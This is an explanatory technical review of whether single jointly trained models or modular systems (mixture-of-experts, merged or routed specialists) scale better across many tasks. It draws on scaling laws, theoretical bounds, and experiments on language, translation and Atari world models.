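# Do monolithic models or modular ensembles scale better across many tasks?

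## What counts as monolithic or modular, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a developer needs an AI system that does mathematics, writes code, translates, and operates software tools such as search engines. The developer can train one network on all four kinds of data, or train a separate network for each and combine them. People usually call the single network monolithic and the collection modular. The developer can combine the four networks by sending each request to the right one, merging them into a single network, or letting them exchange messages. Researchers disagree about which approach gives more ability for the same money as the number of tasks grows.

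In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a finished model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and added mathematics, code, tool use and safety. When they trained the four additions separately and joined them, the result averaged 49.1 over seven categories of test. A single 7-billion-parameter model that they retrained on everything averaged 50.5. The joined system stores five versions of large parts of the network, but its developers can replace the code part without retraining the others. Which system is better depends on whether the comparison counts storage and ease of updating as well as test scores.

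### Three questions behind the word "modular"

The word runs together three properties that a system can have independently of one another:

- Does the developer train all the parts together?
- Does the system use only some of its parts on each input?
- Can the developer take a part out afterwards and leave the rest working?

| Design | Trains its parts together? | Uses only some parts per input? | Lets the developer remove a part? |
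|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | Yes | No | No |
| Jointly trained mixture-of-experts | Yes | Yes | Not by design |
| Merged specialists | No | No | Only by merging again without it |
| Separately trained experts behind a router | No | Usually | Mostly |
| Multi-model system | No | Depends on the set-up | Yes |

A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each piece of text through only a few of them. A specialist is a complete model, or a small set of added weights on a shared base, trained for one domain. Merging uses arithmetic on the parameters of specialists with the same architecture to combine them into one network of the original size. A multi-model system keeps several complete models and links them by routing, voting or messages. Routing runs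 one model per request, while voting runs them all.

The second row causes most of the confusion. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, counts the MoE as modular because it has distinct units of computation and a routing function that chooses among them. But developers usually train the experts and router together from the start and ship them as one unit. If a monolithic model is one network whose parameters train together on all tasks, and a modular system is one whose parts a developer can train, replace or remove separately, then the usual MoE is monolithic, even though it computes sparsely. Evidence that MoEs beat dense models is therefore not evidence for training the parts separately.

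Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* (2024) distinguishes modular from monolithic models by when the router is trained. In the modular methods, which it calls "MoErging", the router is trained after the experts have finished training. The hoped-for benefit, listed in the table's last column, is that if one expert turns out to have learned from personal or copyrighted data, the developer could remove or retrain only that expert.

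Real systems don't fit neatly into the table's rows. Morrison and colleagues' joined model belongs in the fourth row, yet it scored 49.1 with all five of its experts running on every token and 38.8 with two running. The model also averages the experts' attention layers into one shared set, so deleting the code expert would leave some of its training in the shared layers unless the developer averaged them again without that expert.

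### How a language model trains

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts by averaging, over the text, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Each training step shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

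With several tasks in the data, a monolithic model lowers a weighted sum. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, write it as

L_total(θ) = α₁L₁(θ) + α₂L₂(θ) + … + α_K L_K(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L_k for the loss on task k, and α_k for how often task k comes up. A specialist for task k lowers L_k and ignores the rest. The gradient of the sum is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. Where two tasks' gradients agree, training on one improves the other, which is positive transfer. Where they conflict, training on one can make the other worse, which is interference, or negative transfer. A good part of the dispute over monolithic models concerns which effect is larger as K grows.

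Training also comes in stages. Pretraining applies the prediction exercise to a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller set, often worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can use a monolithic approach at one stage and a modular one at the next. Morrison and colleagues started all their experts from the same pretrained base and trained them separately only after that, so their result is little guide to what would happen if four teams each pretrained a model from scratch.

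### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the resources spent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and proposed the form that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by finite training data. The researchers fit all five constants to the data. If a were 0.3, making the model ten times larger would halve the middle term and leave the other two unchanged.

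Training a dense model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute a larger model must train on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. A modular system that beat Gopher at equal compute would therefore have beaten a dense model that was too large for its training data. A fair comparison gives each side its own best split between size and data, which many published baselines have not had.

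The formula's form has held up better than its original constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the formula's published fit disagreed with the 2022 paper's two other methods. The disagreement came from heavy rounding and an optimiser that stopped too early, and a corrected fit agreed with both methods. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses the five-constant form. *Skaling* (2026) lets the size and data terms interact, which roughly halves the error in predictions between measured points on one published set of runs.

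None of these formulas includes the number of tasks. Dividing N and D by four also doesn't predict how four specialists would perform, because a specialist trained only on code is modeling a different kind of text, which has its own values of E, A and B.

### The budgets

A matched-budget comparison holds a stated quantity equal and lets the others vary. Five quantities come up often: total parameters, active parameters, training compute, the resources needed for inference (running the finished system), and engineering effort. The supply of training data is often a sixth.

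Total parameters are all the weights a system stores, and active parameters are those it uses on one token. According to *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), the total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count drives the computation at inference. One model can have more total parameters than another but fewer active ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense model of 14 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that stores 30 billion and activates about 3 billion. The MoE model needs less computation per token but more memory.

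The ranking can flip depending on whether the models are matched on total parameters or active computation. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small MoE performed about as well as a dense model with the same active computation. A dense model with the same total parameter count, about 85 million, clearly beat the MoE but used about 93 times as much active computation in the layers that differed. In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues found the same kind of reversal for Switch Transformer, an early MoE that looked poor for its parameter count but good for its computation and speed.

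When training compute is held equal, a sparse model processes more tokens than a dense one because it uses less compute per token, so it also needs more training data. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoEs with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) held total parameters, compute and unique data equal, letting the MoE repeat its data to use up the compute, and a well-designed MoE still did better. This is about as strict as such a comparison gets, but it tests only sparse computation and doesn't address separate training.

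The same problem arises with complete models. An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs the system combines. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) pooled the predictions of two models with 371 million parameters each. The pair had about 1% lower loss than a single model with 759 million parameters trained on the same 29.5 billion tokens. But the pair only tied with a single model that used the same training compute for 598 million parameters and 36.7 billion tokens. These were existing checkpoints that nobody had tuned for the comparison. Both members of the pair had also trained on the same data, so the result concerns the number of models, not the division of tasks among them.

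A comparison should report inference cost separately from training cost because a developer pays for training once and for inference at every use. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference makes up 80 to 90% of machine-learning work. Parameter counts don't fully measure inference cost, because routing and moving weights through memory take time, and models that message each other generate extra tokens.

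Engineering cost is the hardest to measure, and most papers leave it out. *Position: Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* (2026) calculates a break-even number of uses by dividing the extra cost of building the modular system by what it saves per use, including both lower running costs and the cost of the errors it avoids. The modular system pays for itself only if people use it more often than that. For a tool with few users, the single model can be the better buy even if it is worse at every task.

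This example uses made-up sizes and scores to compare three designs on several budgets. All three use the same training compute, about 9.6 × 10²² operations.

| Invented design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 8 billion | 8 billion | 2 trillion | 70 |
| Four specialists, one per request | 32 billion | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion each | 73 |
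| Large dense model | 32 billion | 32 billion | 0.5 trillion | 75 |

On a machine with room for 8 billion parameters, only the small dense model fits. If memory is plentiful but each token may use only 8 billion parameters, the specialists beat the small dense model by 73 to 70. If the developer can also use four times the computation per token, the large dense model wins. If better translation data arrives later, retraining one specialist takes a quarter of the original compute, while retraining either dense model from the start takes all of it. Because each of the three comes first under some set of constraints, a company selling any of them could publish an accurate table that ranks its own product first.

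### What "scaling across tasks" could mean

Scores are usually averaged over tasks, so the result can depend on which tasks the researchers picked. The retrained model of Morrison and colleagues beats their joined system by 1.4 points on average across seven categories, but nearly all of that gap comes from code, where the retrained model scored 59.6 and the joined system 49.9. Without code, the two averages are within a tenth of a point of each other.

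A developer whose users depend on every task may care more about a system's worst result. Because some tests are harder than others, the shortfall from each task's specialist is a better measure of this than the lowest raw score. On the four added domains, the largest shortfall is 0.8 points for the joined system, in tool use, and 4.2 points for the retrained model, in safety. By this measure the modular system wins, with the same data and the same tests. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) extends the worst-case view with a router meant to perform well even when the proportions of the domains change, and tests its models on different mixes of domains.

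Monolithic and modular systems also differ in the compute needed to add a task. Suppose each domain takes compute c to train. A developer who retrains on everything at each addition uses kc for the kth domain, or cK(K+1)/2 in total for K domains. Training each domain separately uses cK, plus a little for the router. For four domains that is 10c against 4c, and for twenty it is 210c against 20c. Morrison and colleagues criticize monolithic retraining for this quadratic growth, which depends on the domains arriving one at a time. A developer who knows all twenty domains at the start can train once for 20c. With separate training, every new domain also adds parameters that the system must store and, unless the router is good enough to leave most of them idle, run.

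## What theory and synthetic tasks predict

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 0)² on task A and (w − 2)² on task B. A specialist for A sets w to 0, a specialist for B sets it to 2, and each has a loss of zero. A monolithic model that trains equally on both tasks settles at w = 1 and has a loss of 1 on each. If 90% of the training data come from A, the weight settles at 0.2, and the loss is only 0.04 on A but 3.24 on B, the rarer task.

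With a second weight, the model can reduce both losses to zero. It can use a separate weight for each task, or it can keep one shared weight w = 0 and learn a correction c = 2 that it adds only on task B. Either way, the input must indicate which task the model is doing. Otherwise the model must give the same answer to both, however many weights it has. So how much sharing hurts performance depends on whether the model has enough capacity for both answers and whether its input indicates which one to give. Much of the theoretical dispute stems from different assumptions about these two conditions.

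### Gradient conflict

Researchers can look for conflict during training by taking the cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients:

cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

Two tasks' gradients point in the same direction when the cosine between them is 1. If the cosine is 0, a small step that helps one task leaves the other unchanged. If it is below 0, a small step that helps one task hurts the other, which is called gradient conflict. For example, two tasks might share a single weight w and have gradients 2w and 2(w − 2). The cosine is 1 at w = 3, where both gradients are positive, and −1 between w = 0 and w = 2. If training on both tasks starts at w = 3, the gradients therefore point in the same direction at first and in opposite directions later.

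Conflict between tasks during training does not always leave either task with a higher final loss. If the model with a correction starts at w = 1, c = 0, the gradient over (w, c) is (2, 0) for task A and (−2, −2) for task B, and the cosine between them is about −0.71. Ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the two losses still ends at w = 0, c = 2, where both losses are zero. Measured conflicts in real language models are therefore hard to interpret without the final losses.

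### A lower bound on what a generalist loses

Liao and colleagues turn the one-weight case into a general result, which they call the Average Trap. Write θ_k* for the best parameters for task k alone, and θ* for the parameters that joint training settles on. Then

L_total(θ*) ≈ Σ α_k L_k(θ_k*) + Σ (α_k/2) (θ* − θ_k*)ᵀ H_k (θ* − θ_k*)

The sum of the α_k L_k(θ_k*) is the loss K specialists would achieve, and the remaining terms are the penalty for sharing. H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of task k's loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. In the one-weight example, both tasks have a second derivative of 2 and a distance of 1 from their best values, so the formula gives a penalty of exactly 1.

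Liao and colleagues conclude that a monolithic model must give up specialist-level skill as its tasks become more diverse. They assume that each task's loss curves upward in every direction around its best point. This holds for a model with one weight but can fail with two. If task A depends only on one weight and task B only on the other, changing B's weight doesn't affect A's loss, so A has a whole line of equally good settings. B has another line, and the two lines cross at a point where both losses are zero. A large network has billions of parameters, and they are unlikely to all matter to every task.

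The bound also compares the monolithic model with K specialists of the same size. Together, the specialists store K times as many parameters, so the comparison does not give both sides the same memory budget.

Liao and colleagues also argue that specialists need less data. Inputs have D coordinates, but they assume that the inputs for each task lie on a surface with at most d dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. A monolithic learner then needs on the order of ε^(−D) examples to reduce its error to ε, while K specialists with a perfect router need on the order of K^d × ε^(−d). With D = 20, d = 5, four specialists and a target error of 0.1, the monolithic learner needs on the order of 10²⁰ examples and the specialists about 10⁸.

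Most of this enormous gap comes from the set-up. Each specialist receives a map from the raw input to its own low-dimensional surface, while the monolithic learner receives none. The monolithic learner's figure is also a worst case over functions that vary arbitrarily across all D dimensions, even though the paper describes real data as staying on the low-dimensional surfaces. A fairer comparison would let the single network learn the surfaces too, and nothing in the argument shows that it couldn't.

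Liao and colleagues do account for the router's mistakes, by multiplying the chance of picking the wrong specialist by the harm that choice does. For a neural router, their bound on that chance grows as √(K/N), where N is the number of examples the router trained on. For a router built from decision trees, the bound grows only with the logarithm of K. They expect total error to fall and then rise as the number of specialists increases. But the term they label as falling with K has K in its numerator, so it falls only if dividing the tasks more finely also lowers d.

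The analysis also covers agents that pass work along a chain or network, provided errors don't grow without limit along the way. It includes the MoE as an instance of the routing case, so even if every assumption holds, it supports sparse computation but not separate training.

### When a generalist gives up nothing

A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It concerns models that predict the next token, where the right prediction depends on both the preceding text and an underlying state of the world, such as the language of the document. A model may distinguish between two such states or treat them alike.

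Dalla Riva proves that the best loss such a model can reach is exactly the uncertainty that remains when the state is known, plus an excess. The excess equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the states that the model merges, which measures how far a set of probability distributions lies from its own average and is zero when they are all the same. If two states are equally common, and the next word is certainly "left" in one and certainly "right" in the other, a model that merges them can do no better than give each word a probability of one half. Its excess loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, while a model that keeps the states apart has no excess. In general, the excess is zero exactly when the model merges only states that require the same predictions throughout the training data.

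It follows that a generalist with zero excess loss matches every specialist that works from the same information. The loss is an average over contexts, and no context can have a loss below its own floor, so the average can reach the floor only if practically every context does. A specialist therefore cannot do better on its share of the contexts. The proof covers both dense models and MoEs, as long as the weights stay fixed during use. It doesn't cover a separate adapter for each task, because the model then changes from task to task.

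The Average Trap and this theorem are consistent with each other. Liao and colleagues start from a network whose best settings for different tasks conflict. Dalla Riva shows that a network can reach the floor if and only if it can represent every distinction its training data require. New tasks can add distinctions but never remove them, so a network of fixed size may eventually be unable to represent them all. A larger network can represent more distinctions, but broader training data also require more. Dalla Riva therefore treats the absence of excess loss as something to establish for each model and dataset rather than infer from parameter count.

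The theorem describes the best possible predictor but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it. Dalla Riva adds a separate term for the gap between the best possible use of a network's representations and the deployed network's actual use of them, but does not determine the size of that gap. The experiments use very small transformers and a few books in several languages, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The measured excess matched the formula, which confirms the algebra. Nobody can list all the states that a frontier model would have to distinguish, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate how close such a model comes to the floor.

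### A gate over frozen specialists

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* makes a stronger case for separate training because it includes tests on language data as well as theory. Each specialist is trained on one domain, and its weights are then frozen. A small network called a gate reads a text x and gives each specialist k a share g(x, k), and the system's probability for the text is the weighted sum Σ g(x, k) π_k(x). During training, an adversary shifts the mix of domains towards those where the system does worst, and the gate adjusts to reduce the loss there. The paper proves that a gate exists whose error stays bounded for every mix. If the domains don't overlap and are about equally common, the error on the mix is no larger than the error of the worst specialist on its own domain.

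The theoretical comparison with monolithic training starts from an identity:

average error on the separate domains = error on the mix + Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains

The paper calls the divergence "interference" and treats it as a lower bound on the error of monolithic models, but the identity holds for any model, including gated ones. The paper concludes that gating must win on sufficiently diverse domains by comparing two different quantities, an upper bound on the gated system's error on the mix and a lower bound on the monolithic model's average error on the separate domains. If a monolithic model and a gated system both fit the mix perfectly, they assign the same probability to every text and so have the same error on every domain.

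The term is also small. It is the extra loss from not knowing in advance which domain a text will come from, and for three domains it can't exceed ln 3 (about 1.1) over the whole text. The paper's small language test uses texts of 128 tokens, so the term adds less than 0.009 per token.

The measured differences are much larger than that. The researchers trained three specialists of about 6.5 million parameters each on Wikipedia articles, source code and educational web pages. With the gate, the system had about 20 million parameters and a loss of 4.994 per token, compared with 5.133 for a monolithic model of the same total size and 5.080 for a jointly trained MoE of about that size. The gated system also had a lower loss than the monolithic model on all seven mixes of the three domains tested, by between 0.10 and 0.18. In a larger test with three specialists of about 1.6 billion parameters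 each, the gated system had a loss of 4.734, compared with 4.829 for a monolithic model with 4.9 billion parameters.

At equal total parameters, the gated system did better at both sizes. The identity can't explain this, but the amount of training might. The small models trained on 240,000 texts, or about 31 million tokens, which is roughly 1.5 tokens per parameter for the monolithic model, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The 4.9-billion-parameter model is almost 250 times larger than the small one, yet its loss was only 0.3 lower, which suggests that it too was far from fully trained. Small networks that are each trained on one kind of text may well learn faster at this stage without ending up better.

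A counting task in the same paper isolates the conflict. In one domain, each number in a sequence is one more than the number before it, and in the other it is one less. After a single number, the two domains call for opposite predictions. After two numbers, the direction is clear, and a model that compares them can avoid further mistakes. The monolithic networks, which had one layer and trained for 800 steps, kept spreading probability over both directions, even at 1.5 times the size of the gated system. When the test data was split almost equally between the domains, the gated system outperformed even the monolithic networks trained on that exact mix.

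The gate had an advantage because it reads the whole sequence before setting the shares, which a system that writes text one token at a time can't do. However, a router given only the earlier numbers did nearly as well. The input in this task revealed which rule applied, but the small monolithic networks failed to use that information.

The paper also describes a case where separate training should do worse than retraining one model on all the data. One specialist trains on texts about cats and another on texts about dogs, while the combined data also contain texts that compare the two animals. The retrained model can learn to write such comparisons, but a gate can only mix the two specialists, neither of which has learned to write them.

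### When routing pays

All of these arguments for modular systems depend on a router that finds the right part. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate the benefit of routing for two predictors. Each has a small error ε on its own half of the inputs and a larger error δ on the other half. A router that always chooses correctly has a total squared error of 2ε², while any fixed average of the two predictors has at least ((δ − ε)/2)². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, that is 0.02 against at least 0.16. The formula guarantees that routing has the lower error when δ is more than about 3.8 times ε, but not when each predictor is only slightly better on its own half. The result favours routing over a plain ensemble of the same predictors, but it doesn't cover a single network trained on both halves.

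Adding experts can help less when inputs have many dimensions. A study by He and colleagues considers simple experts that each output a constant, with one expert active at a time. Their bound on the worst-case error is inversely proportional to the dth root of the number of experts, where d is the number of input coordinates. With one coordinate, 16 experts cut the bound to a sixteenth, but with ten coordinates it takes 1,024 experts to cut it in half. Real experts are far more capable than constants, so this result is more a warning about high-dimensional inputs than a forecast for any actual MoE.

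They also analyse designs such as DeepSeekMoE, in which a few shared experts run on every token. The shared experts can learn what all the inputs have in common, so the routed experts only have to learn the remaining differences. Like the shared weight plus a correction in the two-task example, this allows sharing and specialization in the same network.

Sparse routing may also make the individual experts easier to identify. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study how accurately a statistician could recover the function that each expert computes from data on the whole system's behaviour. When similar experts all run, a change in one can cancel a change in another. If Δ is the smallest difference between any two of k experts, the bound on the recovery error contains the factor Δ^−(2k−2). When only K of them run on each input, the factor becomes Δ^−(2K−2)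 for the inputs on which those experts are active. With eight experts and Δ = 0.5, running two instead of eight lowers the factor from 16,384 to 4, and running only one lowers it to 1.

These are upper bounds, so the true difficulty may be smaller. They concern the recovery of experts, and the bound on the error of the system's overall predictions doesn't depend on Δ. The result matters most to a developer who wants to know what an expert does before changing or deleting it.

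### Do networks find the right division by themselves?

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this on artificial tasks whose correct division they knew in advance. In the simplest version, the input is two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that specifies one of R rules. The correct output is α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, where α_c and β_c are constants specific to rule c. Two other versions use sequences in which every position has its own rule. In one, the rule determines which other positions to look up and how to combine their contents. In the other, it determines how a running state changes. The models had to predict either the output or its sign, and every training step used new examples.

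The researchers compared four classes of model, and gave the modular ones as many modules as there were rules.

| Model class | What decides how much each module contributes |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is one network |
| Modular | Confidence scores that the modules compute from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned router that sees only the rule label |
| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The correct assignment, which the researchers built in |

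They varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and used five model sizes. With five sets of rules and five random starts for each setting, they trained about 20,000 models.

GT-Modular did best in most of the comparisons, by a large margin when there were many rules. It also learned faster and kept its advantage on inputs unlike the training data, such as numbers with a wider spread. When there were few rules, the monolithic networks often did about as well and sometimes better. The Modular systems, which had to learn their own routing, also generally beat the monolithic networks, but often by a small margin.

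Learned routing held these models back. Mittal and colleagues measured collapse, the extent to which some modules go unused, and specialization, how closely modules and rules match one-to-one. In one example, one module never switches on and another handles two rules. Collapse and poor specialization both got worse as the number of rules grew, which is also when good specialization helped most. Hiding the numbers from the router, as in Modular-op, reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

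The differences come from what the networks learn in training, which neither the Average Trap nor Dalla Riva's theorem addresses. Lack of information can't explain them, because every network received the rule label. A limit on what the monolithic design can represent can't explain them either, because Mittal and colleagues prove that a monolithic network with enough capacity can compute anything that GT-Modular can.

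GT-Modular is like a developer who already knows which data are code and which are mathematics, and trains a specialist on each. Modular is closer to a jointly trained MoE, which has to learn the division during training. In the small language test of the gated specialists, the ranking was the same, with the separately trained system first, the jointly trained MoE second and the single network last. Both experiments suggest that task boundaries are worth using when a developer knows them.

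It is much less certain how far this carries over to large models. Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings without tuning them. They also left out the load-balancing terms that many MoE developers add to the loss to keep all experts in use, though they suggested such terms as a possible remedy. Balance alone wouldn't be enough, because a router that chooses at random uses every module equally and produces no specialization. Scaling experiments can test whether large MoEs overcome the problem.

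The rules were also unrelated. The researchers picked the constants at random, so learning one rule did not help with the next, and with unlimited data the models did not need that help. Positive transfer, the main advantage of a monolithic model, had almost no chance to appear. Real tasks such as translation from French and translation from Spanish have a lot in common, and developers rarely have enough data for all of them. Ordinary text also has no label identifying the right module. For example, a request for a program that checks a proof involves both code and mathematics.

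## Experiments on interference when one model learns many tasks

On real tasks, where positive transfer and interference can both occur, researchers measure the net effect by training one model on many tasks and comparing it with a specialist model on each. When the monolithic model does worse, the cause may be something other than interference. The model may have seen too few examples of a task, or its developers may have chosen training settings that suit the other tasks better. If the tasks came one after another, later training may have overwritten earlier skills, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting is interference in the broad sense, but developers can avoid much of it by training on all the tasks together, so it is more a drawback of training in sequence than of sharing a network.

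### The cost of adding languages

Multilingual models give the cleanest measurements, because researchers can add languages in steps and test each one in the same way. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained over 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of them learned two language pairs, such as English to German and English to Chinese. Every pair had at least 600 million sentences, and training ran almost until the loss stopped falling, so the main limit was model size. For each pair, the test loss followed

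L = β_p N^−α + L_∞

where N is the number of parameters, L_∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and p is the pair's share of the training examples. Changing the share changed β_p but left α and L_∞ about the same.

The formula gives each pair's effective parameter count, the size of a single-pair model that would reach the same loss. As a fraction of N, this is (β₁/β_p)^(1/α). This fraction does not depend on N, so a large shared model divides its capacity between the language pairs in the same proportions as a small one. The loss penalty from sharing still shrinks as the model grows, because it is proportional to N^−α.

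For translation out of English, the effective fraction of the model each language pair got was close to its share of the training. A model trained equally on two pairs did about as well on each as a single-pair model half its size. Two separate half-size models would therefore take the same storage and translate about as well, with half the computation per sentence. Translation into English showed clear positive transfer. In both directions, pairs with a small share of the training got a larger fraction of the model than that share. With 5% of the training, English-to-German got the equivalent of more than 15% of the model, and a pair translating into English with the same share got more than 30%. If this pattern holds with more languages, a shared model suits a developer with many small tasks better than one with two large tasks.

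Longer lists of languages appear in the work of Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They carried out 774 training runs with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary next-token prediction. For models that train on K languages in equal shares, they fitted

L = L_∞ + A K^φ/N^α + B K^ψ/D^β

where D is the number of tokens per language. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that languages compete for the model's capacity, and the negative ψ means that each language needs less data of its own when others are present. With 50 languages, the size term is 54% larger than with one, and the data term is 14% smaller.

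To serve four times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. The alternative is to train four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages. The fitted formula gives both options the same loss, and their costs, as multiples of the original model's, are these:

| Cost | One larger shared model | Four separate models |
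|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.4 | 4 |
| Active parameters per token | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training tokens | 2.74 | 4 |
| Training compute | 3.84 | 4 |

The shared model needs about two-thirds less storage and a third less data, but 40% more computation per token. Training compute is nearly equal. These figures are averages from a formula that treats all languages as interchangeable and does not account for repeated data. English, which gains least from the other languages, had the largest penalty from multilingual training.

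By the same formula, adding a second language reduces a model's effective size by about 15%, far less than the loss of half that Fernandes and colleagues measured for translation out of English. The two studies differ in task, architecture and length of training, so the loss from adding a task in one setting is a poor guide to the loss in another.

Longpre and colleagues also compared multilingual models with monolingual ones at the same size and the same total number of tokens. The loss on each language rose steadily with the number of languages. Part of that rise comes from having less data per language, since a 50-language model is trained on a fiftieth as much text in each language as a monolingual model. Larger models and longer training both reduced the penalty, and model size had the larger effect.

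The effect also depends on which languages share the model. The researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts and counted the tokens each needed to match a monolingual model. A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed twice as many, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian, while Urdu and Pashto scored poorly with every partner. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, so even languages that shared a script interfered with each other on average. The scores improved as models grew. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A. The researchers measured only some of the pairs directly and estimated the rest from experiments that needed less compute.

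Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from pairing German with French instead of Chinese. They had so much data for every language that a related one may have added little.

These measured relationships let Longpre and colleagues predict the loss for new mixtures. They replaced a language's own token count with an effective count, which adds the tokens of other languages at a learned discount:

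D_eff = D_own + Σ τ_i D_i + τ_other D_other

Here τ_i is the value of one token of language i to the target language, and the full version also discounts repeated text. On held-out mixtures, this law explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 61% for the Chinchilla formula.

Training a multilingual checkpoint further on a single language gave a better model than training from scratch on that language, until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that, the model trained from scratch was better. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual checkpoint, which is reasonable when many specialist models are built from the same checkpoint.

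### One model for 26 Atari games

Video games have less in common than languages, which are all text and describe the same world. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained networks to predict an Atari game's next screen and reward after each action. Such a network is called a world model because a game-playing program can practise on its predictions instead of the real game. Each of 26 games supplied 100,000 recorded steps, about two hours of play. Kim trained one model per game and one model on all 26.

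When both models had roughly 75 million parameters, the single-game model had lower loss than the multi-game model in all four games that Kim compares directly. This shows a clear penalty for sharing one model across games, although 26 single-game models have almost 2 billion parameters in total.

The two designs also responded differently to size. Among the single-game models, which ranged from 6 million to 300 million parameters, larger ones did better in 12 games and about the same in six. In six others, including *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Breakout*, larger models memorized the recordings and predicted new play less well. In the last two, *Pong* and *Q\*bert*, performance got worse with size and then recovered. By contrast, once the shared model was large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly, adding parameters, up to a total of about 1.2 billion, improved its predictions or left them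 unchanged in every game.

Kim attributes the stability to the variety of the games, which makes memorizing any one of them less useful. But the shared model also had 26 times as much data, which would reduce memorization even without variety. Preliminary results suggest that the shared model remains stable under a fixed training budget, though the single-game models still had the lowest losses. So a developer who can tune a separate model for each game gets better predictions that way, while one who can't runs less risk with a single large model.

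Better predictions generally led to better play. In three of four games, programs that practised inside the better-sized single-game model scored significantly higher in the real game, and in the fourth, model size made little difference. Kim tested only single-game models this way, so the effect of sharing a model across games on actual play remains unmeasured.

### One task against 300

The experiments described so far test models on tasks they trained on, but developers also hope that training on many tasks will prepare a model for new ones. A much-discussed result seemed to count against this. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a broad collection of tasks with written instructions, with 296 specialists, each a small adapter trained on the same frozen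 base model. The best specialist, trained on the single task of answering commonsense questions about short passages, averaged 54.63 on 11 unfamiliar datasets, against 51.43 for T0-3B.

The "300+ tasks" are 296 differently worded prompts from only 36 datasets. The researchers also picked the winning specialist by its score on the same 11 datasets, and only seven of the 296 specialists beat T0-3B. The winner's advantage came from three tests of choosing a plausible continuation, which resemble its training task. It gained between 12 and 17 points on those tests but averaged about one point less than T0-3B on the other eight datasets. On a separate set of 13 datasets, it led by 1.29 points.

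A fairer test used a program that picked a specialist for each dataset by matching sample questions to the training data. This system averaged 53.48, still two points above T0-3B, but it had to store 296 adapters of about 100 million parameters each, nearly 30 billion in total on top of the base model. T0-11B, a larger model in the same family, scored 60.76 with 11 billion parameters. Perfect selection would have raised the specialists' average to 63.37, so the program missed most of the potential gain.

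The specialists and their selector beat T0-3B by an average of 10.4 points on the tasks it had trained on. This is better evidence of interference, but the specialists used adapters on a frozen base and had their own training recipe, which may explain part of the gap.

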